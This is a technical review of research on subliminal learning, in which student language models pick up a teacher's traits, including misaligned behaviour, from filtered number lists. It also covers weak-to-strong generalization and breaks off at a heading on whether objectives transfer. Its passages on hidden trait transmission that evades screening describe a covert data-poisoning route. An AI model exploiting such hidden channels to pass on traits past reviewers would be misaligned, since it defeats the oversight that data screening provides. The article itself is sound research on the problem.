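In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a particular trait to a copy of a trained language model, the base model. They used either fine-tuning, which means training the model further, or a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every input. In the best-known case, the system prompt told the model to love owls. They gave this teacher short sequences of numbers to continue and discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of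 the base model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favorite animal in many different ways.

The student named owls much more often than the base model did. Results were similar for other animals and for trees, and for teachers that wrote code or step-by-step math solutions. Misaligned behavior also passed to students, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports this for several training methods.

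Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned control students on lists that the base model had written without the system prompt, to check that training on numbers doesn't itself create a preference for owls. They also searched the lists for signs of the trait, but language models could not reliably detect it, and the researchers found none in the many examples they read.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a cat-loving teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The base model named cats as its favorite animal in 3.1% of 2,000 answers, the control student in 2.9%, and the student of the cat-loving teacher in 91.1%. Transfer was weaker when the teacher responded to gibberish (63.1%) or medical questions (34.3%) instead of numbers.

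A student may acquire a topic from its teacher without the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named cats in 42% of answers, students of cat-hating teachers in 39%, and the base model in 8%. The teacher's attitude did matter for the color crimson. Students called it their favorite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it, but in only 3% if their teacher hated it.

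In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, transfer usually failed when teacher and student had different base models. Number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. Transfer did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. They concluded that the lists contain patterns specific to one set of weights, not information about owls that any model could learn.

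### Digits learned from random noise

Cloud and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small network that classifies MNIST digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment with 100 different random starts in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has two layers of 256 ReLU units, ten class outputs (one per digit), and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on labeled digits using only the class outputs. This also changed the auxiliary outputs, because all the outputs depend on the same hidden layers.

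The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. Its training included no digits, labels or class outputs. Its class outputs still identified 55% of the test digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

In a similar experiment with one hidden layer, Li and colleagues found that the student reached 75% accuracy when it started from the same weights as the teacher and 9.5% when it started from different ones. When they froze the hidden layer and trained only the auxiliary output weights, accuracy stayed at 8.4%, the same as the untrained student's. When they froze the output weights and trained only the hidden layer, it reached 73%. The student's ability to recognize digits therefore comes from changes in its hidden layer.

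### One step toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, a single small training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. For squared error, the argument takes only a few lines. Madl (2026) gives a similar derivation in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*.

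Put all the weights of the shared start into one long list, $w_0$. The teacher's weights are $w_0 + \delta$, where δ is a small change. Let J now stand for the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights: each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one weight, at the shared start. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately Jδ. The student's error is $\frac12\|J\delta\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to the student's weights is $-J^TJ\delta$. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes the student's weights by

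$$\Delta = \eta J^TJ\delta, \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\delta^TJ^TJ\delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The product is zero only if, to this approximation, the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the chosen inputs. Otherwise the step points partly toward the teacher, and with a small enough learning rate it brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's. With many inputs, $J^TJ$ is averaged over them, and the conclusion is the same. For cross-entropy on a softmax output, $\|J\delta\|^2$ becomes the variance of the logit changes under the student's probabilities, which can't be negative either.

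If the teacher got its trait from a single small gradient step on some loss L, then δ points down the slope of L. Because the student's step has a component along δ, it also lowers L, or at least doesn't raise it. In the MNIST experiment, L is the error on digits, so training the student to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on noise should improve the student's digit recognition.

In a simple example, the teacher and student each have one hidden unit with activity $h = w\xi$, a class output of 3h and an auxiliary output of 2h. The output weights stay fixed. Both networks start with w = 1, and training on the class output moves the teacher's w to 1.1. For the input ξ = 1, the teacher's auxiliary output is then 2.2 and the student's is 2. One training step on the auxiliary output moves the student's w by $\eta \times 2 \times 2 \times 0.1 = 0.4\eta$, toward the teacher's. If training continues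 until the auxiliary outputs match, the student's w reaches 1.1 and its class output rises from 3 to the teacher's 3.3.

If the student's auxiliary output weight is −2 instead of 2, the student must move w to −1.1 to match the teacher's auxiliary output. Its class output is then −3.3, the negative of the teacher's, even though the two auxiliary outputs match exactly.

### Beyond one small step

The theorem covers only the first step and guarantees only its general direction. The step can still be almost at right angles to the teacher's change. Madl calls the cosine of the angle between the two "coverage". Madl found that coverage predicted how well MNIST students would learn digits from 54 kinds of noise, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Madl had expected high-frequency noise to transfer little, but students trained on it reached an accuracy of 82.5%. Its coverage was only 0.056, an angle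 of about 87 degrees, but this was high compared with other kinds of noise.

After the first step, the student is no longer at the shared starting weights, so the proof doesn't cover later steps. Kitkana and Arora measured whether those steps also helped with digits. The gradient for matching auxiliary outputs had a positive cosine with the gradient for classifying digits on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was 0.0075. Two random directions in the network's 270,000-dimensional weight space would typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. Transfer thus seems to accumulate from many tiny contributions, mostly in the same direction.

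To test this, they removed the helpful component from every step that had one. Accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, although the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the alignment matters, but part of the drop may come from the harmful components, which the test left in place on the other steps.

Li and colleagues extended the calculation to many steps. They split each student update into a part that always improves the class outputs, a part that comes from drifting weights, and a part that comes from the teacher's other training examples. They assume, without proof, that the last two average out over time.

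Large changes to the teacher also cause difficulty, because the difference in outputs is then no longer close to Jδ. Madl found that the cosine similarity between the student's actual first step and the step predicted from δ fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as the teacher moved further from its starting weights.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee full recovery. Even if J stayed constant throughout training, each step would change the remaining difference d between the two sets of weights by $-\eta J^TJd$. Any part of d that doesn't affect the outputs on the training inputs would never shrink. A shared start can also fail to produce lasting transfer. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) widened the last hidden layer of MNIST networks with identical starts. The teacher's accuracy stayed high, but the student's accuracy first rose and then collapsed in very wide networks,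 where training changed the output weights too much.

### No symmetry to break

Combining the results on subliminal learning with those on specialization in committee machines suggests why these students avoid a long plateau, though the papers on subliminal learning don't make this comparison. In Saad and Solla's student, each unit has to come to match one teacher unit, and only small random differences favor one pairing over another.

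When the student and teacher start from the same weights, each student unit is already paired with a teacher unit, because it is a copy of that unit before the teacher was trained. Suppose that every unit's weight vector starts with length 1, and that the teacher's training adds to each a component of length 0.1 at right angles to it. Each student unit is then about six degrees from its own teacher unit and, with many random inputs, close to 90 degrees from all the others. The overlap table R is therefore nearly diagonal before the student's training begins, whereas Saad and Solla's student reaches such a state only at the end of training.

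This inference fits the results of Stanton and colleagues and of Barbier and colleagues. Their students matched the teacher far better when they started at or partway to the teacher's weights than when they started from random weights.

The inference is strongest for a lightly fine-tuned teacher. It is weaker for the MNIST teacher, which trains from random weights and whose units may move far from where they began. None of these studies measured the overlaps between individual student and teacher units, so it is unknown whether the students recover the teacher's units or only learn to produce similar outputs.

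### Which tokens carry the trait

The theorem explains why imitation can pass on a trait, but not which part of a list of numbers carries it. A language model writes the list one token at a time, and each token here is a number or digit. A teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats usually favor the same next token, but occasionally they favor different ones. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) calls the tokens where they differ divergence tokens. Divergence tokens make up about 5% of the data, according to Brockers and colleagues. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded them from the loss, most of the transfer disappeared. They also found that fine-tuning a single early layer was enough for transfer, and that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

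Zur and colleagues had earlier proposed token entanglement as an explanation, in which raising a model's probability for "owl" also raises its probability for certain unrelated tokens, such as "087". Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer doesn't require such links. But Madl showed that links between tokens can transmit a trait when the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities.

In Madl's experiment, the teacher strongly favored one token, for example "seven", and the loss excluded that token. The student's probability for it still rose from 0.00007 to about 0.5. Each token has a weight vector in the output layer, and Madl made the vector for "seven" perpendicular to those of its closest neighbors, such as "eight" and "nine". With this edit, the probability fell below 0.001. But when the training data was lists of numbers, a preference for a digit rose to only 0.017 even without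 the edit, so entanglement may play a minor role there.

The order of the numbers may also matter. Cloud and colleagues shuffled numbers across a teacher's lists and found much less transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a different result with smaller models. They replaced every number in the training lists with a random one, drawn according to how often the teacher began a list with it. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion. The relative importance of frequency and order evidently depends on the model.

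### A single direction in the activations

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the trait inside the models. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behavior. To find the teacher's vector, they took its average activations under the prompt "You love cats" and subtracted its average activations under a neutral prompt. They found the student's vector by comparing the student's activations before and after fine-tuning.

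The two vectors pointed in similar directions, and interventions at both ends of the process supported a causal role:

- Removing the teacher's vector while it wrote the number lists eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even though the teacher still had its prompt.
- Adding the vector to a base model without the prompt produced lists that passed on the trait.
- Adding the student's vector to the base model made it name the animal much more often.
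- Undoing the change along this vector in the trained student removed more than half of the trait.

This account also helps predict which traits transfer. In Qwen, the four animals whose vectors didn't change the base model's answers also didn't transfer to students. Amjith and colleagues found further support in a model that also processes images. After training on number lists alone, students' representations of unrelated photographs were slightly closer to those of pictures of the teacher's trait. Adding one constant vector to the base model produced an even larger shift.

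However, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students imitate a steering vector only if the teacher had one, not if the teacher's trait came from a prompt. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt likewise recovered from the student a vector they had placed in the teacher, but preliminary attempts with prompted teachers failed. These findings conflict with Blank and colleagues' main experiments, which used prompted teachers. Blank and colleagues also say that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect. There is therefore good evidence that a single direction is one mechanism, but it is unclear how much of the effect it explains when the trait comes from a prompt.

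A related dispute concerns LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The rank of the product limits the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none with full fine-tuning, where every weight can change freely. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning, and none when they used plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

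In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that intermediate LoRA ranks had appeared to transfer best because all ranks were trained with the same learning rate. When they used the best learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred most. After training on 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of answers and a fully fine-tuned student in 3%. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also produced strong transfer. Plain gradient descent produced transfer too, given enough different examples. Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they combined plain gradient descent with full fine-tuning, so neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary.

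Feng and colleagues suggest that the teacher's trait is a simple change that accounts for all the lists at once. A flexible student can memorize a small set of lists instead, but a student is more likely to learn the simple change if it is restricted or the set is larger. Consistent with this, students with high-rank updates acquired less of the trait when they saw the same 10,000 lists 40 times than when they saw 25,800 lists twice.

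The trait may also appear only in contexts that resemble the student's training. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student fine-tuned with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50% of answers with that prompt and 13% without it, compared with 9% for the base model.

### Matching output layers

Brockers and colleagues tested which parts of the shared starting weights matter in MNIST networks. They gave one part of the student new random weights at a time and kept the teacher's starting weights in the rest.

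The student still learned to recognize digits when both hidden layers had new weights, provided it had enough auxiliary outputs. New auxiliary output weights greatly reduced transfer, and new class output weights eliminated it. Transfer worked even for a convolutional network and for students with one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher when the output weights were the same.

In their explanation, the student can match the auxiliary outputs only if its last hidden layer comes to represent inputs as the teacher's does. The student's class output weights are not trained, so they produce the right classes from this representation only if they already resemble the teacher's. In the one-unit example above, the auxiliary weight was reversed, so the student learned a reversed activity and its class output was wrong.

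This also suggests that the inference about symmetry extends to shared output weights. If the student's output weights stay close to the teacher's, the units in its last hidden layer can't be swapped without changing the outputs, so each unit affects the outputs in a particular way even if its incoming weights are random. Sharing the output layer may therefore do much of what sharing hidden weights would otherwise do to match student units with teacher units. With only a few auxiliary outputs, many different hidden activities would produce the same output values, which may be why these students need more auxiliary outputs.

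### Whether a shared start is necessary

Li and colleagues call starting from the same weights a strict prerequisite for transfer, while Brockers and colleagues conclude that it isn't one. Brockers and colleagues found that a difference in the class output weights alone reduces the student's accuracy to chance. The two groups' MNIST results are therefore compatible if Li and colleagues' student with different starting weights also had different class output weights.

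The one-step calculation shows what different starts change. Suppose that teacher and student have the same architecture but different base weights, with sensitivities $J_T$ and $J_S$. Compare a student of the teacher with a control student trained on the outputs of the teacher's base model. After one step, their weights differ by $\eta J_S^TJ_T\delta$, and the product with δ is

$$\eta\,(J_S\delta)\cdot(J_T\delta)$$

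If both networks start from the same weights, this is a square and can't be negative. Otherwise it can have either sign, so the guarantee no longer holds. Transfer is still possible, though, if the same change in weights tends to affect both networks' outputs in similar ways.

Tang and colleagues tested language models that differed in specific respects. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on the teachers' number lists, with many combinations of training settings. The table shows the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the typical increase among those students. "Initial weights" are the random weights a model had before it learned language. Models in the "same model" rows share both these weights and everything they learned afterwards.

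| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
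| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these conditions produced more transfer than chance would explain, so a shared start isn't necessary for language models either, but it makes the transfer much larger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

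Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when students wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's full probabilities at each position. A shared base model brought no consistent advantage. Although the text contained none of the screened animal words, the training signal included the teacher's probabilities for animal names. In tests that used only the teacher's most probable tokens, removing the animal names from the loss left almost no transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to one with 410 million. Much of the transfer between different models in this setting may therefore come from a fairly direct signal about animals.

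Madl also found that preferences for single tokens transferred whatever weights the student started from. The proposed reason is that trained language models develop similar relations between the token vectors in their output layers. Brockers and colleagues similarly propose that matching output layers can replace matching hidden weights. They suggest that in a language model the number tokens act as auxiliary outputs and the animal tokens as class outputs, but they tested only image classifiers.

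An acquired skill was harder to pass between models than a preference. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points when fine-tuning changed only the attention weights of both teacher and student. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.8% before training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.5% after, while its control scored 9.3%.

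## What a stronger student takes from a weaker supervisor

A student that reproduces its supervisor also reproduces the supervisor's errors. This matters little in ordinary distillation, where the teacher is usually the better model. In weak-to-strong training, however, engineers train a more capable model on labels from a less capable one, and they want the student to do better than its labels. They do this because people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably check. Training on the supervisor's outputs pulls the student toward the supervisor, so the student can only do better if something keeps it from copying completely.

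### The performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment at OpenAI, using language models from the GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels to make the supervisor, then fine-tuned a large pretrained model on the supervisor's predictions for new examples. To find out what the large model could achieve, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling in their measure, the performance gap recovered:

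$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In one test with images, the supervisor was AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and the student was built on DINO, a vision model pretrained without any labels. The supervisor's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 41.5%.

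In the main experiments, students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

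Burns and his co-authors then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term made the results slightly worse for smaller students.

Without this term, students clearly copied some errors. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with their supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must make the same mistake on at least 10%, because both can be right on at most 70%.

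### The projection argument

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) uses a short geometric argument to prove that, under certain conditions, a student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount that the two disagree. Error and disagreement are both measured as average squared differences over all inputs. Let f be the true function, u the supervisor's function and s the student's. The proof assumes that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. It also assumes that f is in the set and that training finds s, the function in the set closest to u.

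Now move the student a small fraction t of the way toward the truth. The result, $s + t(f-s)$, is still in the set, so it can't be closer to u than s is:

$$\big\langle (s + t(f-s) - u)^2 \big\rangle = \langle (s-u)^2\rangle + 2t\,\langle (f-s)(s-u)\rangle + t^2\langle (f-s)^2\rangle \;\ge\; \langle (s-u)^2\rangle$$

For very small t the last term of the expansion is negligible, so $\langle (f-s)(s-u)\rangle$ can't be negative. The supervisor's error is therefore

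$$\langle (f-u)^2\rangle = \langle (f-s)^2\rangle + \langle (s-u)^2\rangle + 2\langle (f-s)(s-u)\rangle \;\ge\; \langle (f-s)^2\rangle + \langle (s-u)^2\rangle$$

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between student and supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. It is exactly 0.15 if the student learns a weighted sum of fixed features, because the student can then move away from f as well as toward it, so the product term must be zero.

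The argument needs four conditions:

- The set must be convex. This holds when engineers train only the last linear layer of a pretrained model. It fails when they train the hidden layers, since the average of two committees with K hidden units generally needs 2K units.
- The set must contain the truth. If the student can only come within an average squared distance ε of it, the bound on the student's error rises by an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.
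- Training must find the closest function over all inputs. With P examples there are further terms proportional to $P^{-1/4}$, so halving them takes 16 times as many examples.
- The loss must be the squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to other losses, including cross-entropy. They also replaced convexity with weighted averages of k student models, at the cost of an error term that vanishes as k grows.

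Charikar and colleagues tested the relation on synthetic data, on language data and on predictions of molecular properties. In the molecular tests, a 12-layer transformer learned from much smaller two-layer ones. The student's improvement over its supervisor closely matched its disagreement with that supervisor. For one property, they compared students trained by eight different supervisors, and the student with the lowest value of supervisor error minus disagreement (0.90) also had the lowest true error (1.07). The true error was above 0.90, presumably because this student could not represent the truth exactly.

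Disagreement can accompany a loss of accuracy as well as an improvement. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that a model with poor features learned from one with good features, the disagreement matched the student's loss of accuracy instead. The same happened without the swap when both models were pretrained on little data, because the larger model then learned worse features than the smaller one.

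### Averaging over possible supervisors

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither a convex set nor one that contains the truth. They consider all the supervisors that different training data and random choices could have produced, and average the errors over them. For squared error, they obtain

$$E_{\text{student}} \;\le\; E_{\text{supervisor}} - \text{disagreement} + 2\sqrt{E_{\text{student}}\,D}$$

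where D measures how far the student's predictions are from the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to this same student. If the student predicts that average, D is zero and the student is better by the full disagreement. The reason is that random errors of individual supervisors cancel in the average.

The worked example has a linear supervisor with N inputs, whose weights vary randomly between training runs, and a very wide student trained on P of its labels, where P < N. As the networks grow, D vanishes and the disagreement approaches $B(1 - P/N)$, where B is the variance of the supervisor's outputs between runs. At P/N = 0.6, the improvement is 0.4B. The example is extreme because its assumptions make the supervisor's output, averaged over runs, negligible next to the random variation, so the student improves by discarding noise rather than by finding a signal.

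Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Averaging the predictions of several supervisors, each trained on a different part of the data, lowered the students' loss. This fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because averaged labels are usually more accurate anyway. Modifying the loss for examples where the supervisor was unsure raised accuracy in predicting human preferences from 66.0% to 69.2% at best. On a second dataset, about harmless answers, it added at most 0.9 percentage points.

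### Why unlimited labels remove the improvement

A strong student can often represent both the supervisor's function and the true one. The function in the student's set closest to the supervisor's is then the supervisor's own, so the disagreement and the improvement are both zero. The classical results on oversized students lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the true function is a committee of three error-function units, the supervisor is a committee of two, and a ten-unit student trains on unlimited noise-free outputs from the supervisor. If the student's error on these labels reaches zero, it has recovered the supervisor's two units, and its eight surplus units add nothing to the output. The student has room for the third true unit, but fitting the labels does not require it.

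Burns and colleagues likewise expected that a student trained on unlimited data would imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. The improvements they measured must therefore come from something else. The student may be unable to predict the supervisor's errors, its earlier training may bias it toward correct answers, training may stop early, or there may be too few labels to determine the supervisor's function.

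### Errors that are hard to predict

Burns and colleagues tested how much the type of error matters, using simple classifiers that answered science questions from a language model's features. Each supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could imitate it exactly and barely improved on it. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the correct label is still the more common one for every kind of input, so the truth fits the labels best. When the researchers added random errors to the labels of an imitable supervisor, the student removed those errors but kept the systematic ones, roughly recovering the supervisor's original accuracy.

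Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did. A lack of capacity can't explain this, because a real supervisor's errors are partly systematic and a larger student should be better at imitating them. Pretraining probably gave the larger models features that made the correct answers easier to learn from limited data than the supervisor's mistakes.

Measurements of the students' activations support this explanation. A linear classifier trained with correct labels on the pretrained models' last-layer activations averaged 72% accuracy across several tasks. After the models were fine-tuned on the supervisor's flawed labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the students' activations, and these classifiers were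 noticeably more accurate than the students' own outputs.

These results may be too optimistic about people supervising more capable systems, for two reasons. The language models had probably seen similar tasks in their pretraining text, although this doesn't apply to the DINO experiment. Also, a model trained on human text may predict human errors very well, which would make those errors easy to imitate.

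### Stopping before the student learns the errors

A student that would eventually copy its supervisor may pass through a better state on the way. In random feature networks, the hidden units have fixed random weights and only the output weights learn. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, gave the supervisor a limited number of hidden units and the student an unlimited number, a setup they took from Medvedev and others. The supervisor learns the truth as well as its size allows. The student starts with zero output and learns each component of the supervisor's function at its own rate ψ. After time t, it has acquired a share

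$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

of that component. Suppose that the true function has a rate of 1 and the supervisor's error a rate of 0.01. At t = 5 the student has acquired 99% of the true function and 5% of the error. At t = 500 it has acquired 99% of the error too.

When the true function has a single degree of complexity and training stops at a well-chosen time, the student's error is on the order of the supervisor's error squared. If the variance of the true function is 1 and the supervisor's error is 0.01, the student's error is around 0.0001, apart from constant factors. No stopping time can give an error below the square. When the function mixes simple and complex parts, the best stopping time for one part may be too late for another, and the improvement is smaller. The student can't recover any part that is too complex for the supervisor to represent, and this missing part can limit the improvement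 to a constant factor.

The calculation relies on an unproved approximation, which agreed well with simulations of up to 28 inputs. Oliveira and Paquette didn't test language models, but Burns and colleagues had already seen that stopping time affects them. When the two models differed greatly in size, accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task. But finding that moment required correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels gave a PGR about 10 points lower.

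### Learning a feature that the supervisor lacks

A student whose hidden units learn can go further than one with fixed features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows this for a linear supervisor and a ReLU student. Each input consists of noise and two signals, which can be easy or hard. A hard signal is a pattern that appears with either sign, and both versions indicate the same class. A linear supervisor responds to the two versions in opposite ways, so it does no better than chance when both signals are hard. In the student, some ReLU units can respond to one version and others to its opposite.

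The student learns the hard signals from inputs that also contain an easy one. The supervisor uses the easy signal to label these inputs correctly, and the student learns to associate the hard signal with the same label. It can then classify inputs on which its supervisor guesses. Oliveira and Paquette's student can't do this, because its hidden units don't learn and its inputs don't combine easy and hard signals in this way.

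In simulations, 30% of inputs contained only hard signals, and the supervisor's accuracy was 85%. The outcome depended on the number of labels:

- With 75 labels, the student memorized them and was about as accurate as the supervisor.
- With 2,000 labels, it fitted all of them, including the wrong ones, and still outperformed the supervisor.
- With 20,000 labels, it became almost perfect early in training, while it still contradicted the wrong labels. Further training then reduced its accuracy to about the supervisor's level or below.

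Oh and colleagues proved that the early improvement occurs but not that overtraining undoes it. They explain the reversal by saying that the student's errors on correctly labeled examples soon become small, so those examples stop influencing the weights, while the mislabeled ones keep changing them. The student then gradually loses the hard signals.

They also tried modified MNIST digits, some of them very faint. The student was worse than its supervisor with 500 labels (84.6% against 86.1%), better with 1,000 (88.3% against 85.9%), and only slightly better with 2,500 (86.6% against 85.9%). Results varied by one to four points between runs, so the student's drop from 1,000 to 2,500 labels is weak evidence of a real decline. They did not test language models.

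### Too few labels to copy the supervisor

A shortage of labels can help a student improve on its supervisor even if the student has no other advantage. In Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, supervisor and student are linear models with N weights each, and both train until they fit their labels exactly. If several weight vectors fit, training selects the shortest. The student's weight vector is then the projection of the supervisor's onto the space spanned by the student's P training inputs. If P is at least N, this space contains every direction, so the student is identical to its supervisor and does not improve on it.

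With fewer labels, the student loses part of the supervisor's weight vector, both signal and error. It tends to keep more in directions where the inputs vary strongly, which helps if the supervisor's error is concentrated in other directions. For inputs whose variance in the i-th direction falls as $i^{-a}$, with a between 1 and 2, a large student outperforms a large supervisor trained on noisy labels at any fixed ratio P/N below 1. With a between 2 and about 2.4, P/N must also exceed a threshold. If P stays fixed while N grows and the noise is low, a student trained on very few labels does worse than its supervisor.

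In this model, the student does not improve on its supervisor when inputs vary equally in all directions, because signal and error shrink by the same factor. Xu and colleagues' example has such inputs and still shows an improvement, because the supervisor's output there is almost entirely noise, so any shrinking helps.

Zeinalpour and Najafi also analyzed a student with more random features than its supervisor. If there are fewer labels than student features, the number of labels must lie within a limited range. If there are fewer student features than labels, more labels help, but the student must be wide enough. If both are abundant, the student again copies the supervisor.

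They tested only these simple models. For language models, they cite a large study of distillation by Busbridge and others, who found that adding teacher-labeled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than its teacher.

### Choosing a supervisor by the errors the student inherits

If a student filters out some errors and keeps others, the most accurate supervisor need not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for students that learn a weighted sum of fixed features. Write the supervisor's function as the truth plus an error e, and split e into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student can represent and a part $e_\perp$ that it can't. With A for the squared error that would remain even with correct labels,

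$$E_{\text{supervisor}} = \langle e_\parallel^2\rangle + \langle e_\perp^2\rangle, \qquad E_{\text{student}} = A + \langle e_\parallel^2\rangle$$

The student inherits all of the first part of the error and none of the second. It outperforms its supervisor only if $\langle e_\perp^2\rangle$ is greater than A. When A is zero, this reduces to the earlier projection argument.

Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This happens, for instance, if A is 2 and the supervisor has an error of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. If the student can represent only the direction with the smaller error, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the other direction, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's.

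Unlabeled data can't always show which case applies. In another example, two possible truths fit the same inputs, supervisor outputs and trained students. Learning from the first supervisor reduces the error by 3 under one truth and increases it by 1 under the other, and these effects are swapped for the second supervisor. Some correct labels are therefore necessary, but perhaps not many. The expected added error from choosing the wrong mixture of supervisors falls in inverse proportion to the number of correct labels. It grows no faster than the number of supervisors minus one, and doesn't depend on how many features the student has.

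All of Li and Cai's experiments used synthetic data, and they leave open how often accuracy is misleading in practice. For language models, they cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) as evidence that more than the supervisor's accuracy matters. That study used supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks, and examined whether the similarity between supervisor and student before training predicts how much the student improves. The idea is that a student can combine its own knowledge with its supervisor's. If a student is right on 60% of questions and its supervisor on 70%, and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 88%. If the student misses every question its supervisor misses, that figure falls to 70%, and the student has little to add.

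## Whether imitation passes on a supervisor's objectives

Anyone with the correct answers can check which errors a student has copied, but the student's objective is harder to check. An objective is what a system's internal computation selects its outputs to achieve, and two systems with the same outputs can have different objectives. A trait is only a regularity in behavior, such as often naming owls. The difference between an objective and a trait matters when a student acts in situations its training didn't cover.

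To conclude that a student acquires its supervisor's objective from its outputs, one needs four premises:

1. The supervisor's outputs come from an internal objective.
2. The outputs that the student sees fit that objective and no other.
3. A student with the same outputs computes them in the same way.
4. Training finds such a student.

### Whether there is an objective to pass on

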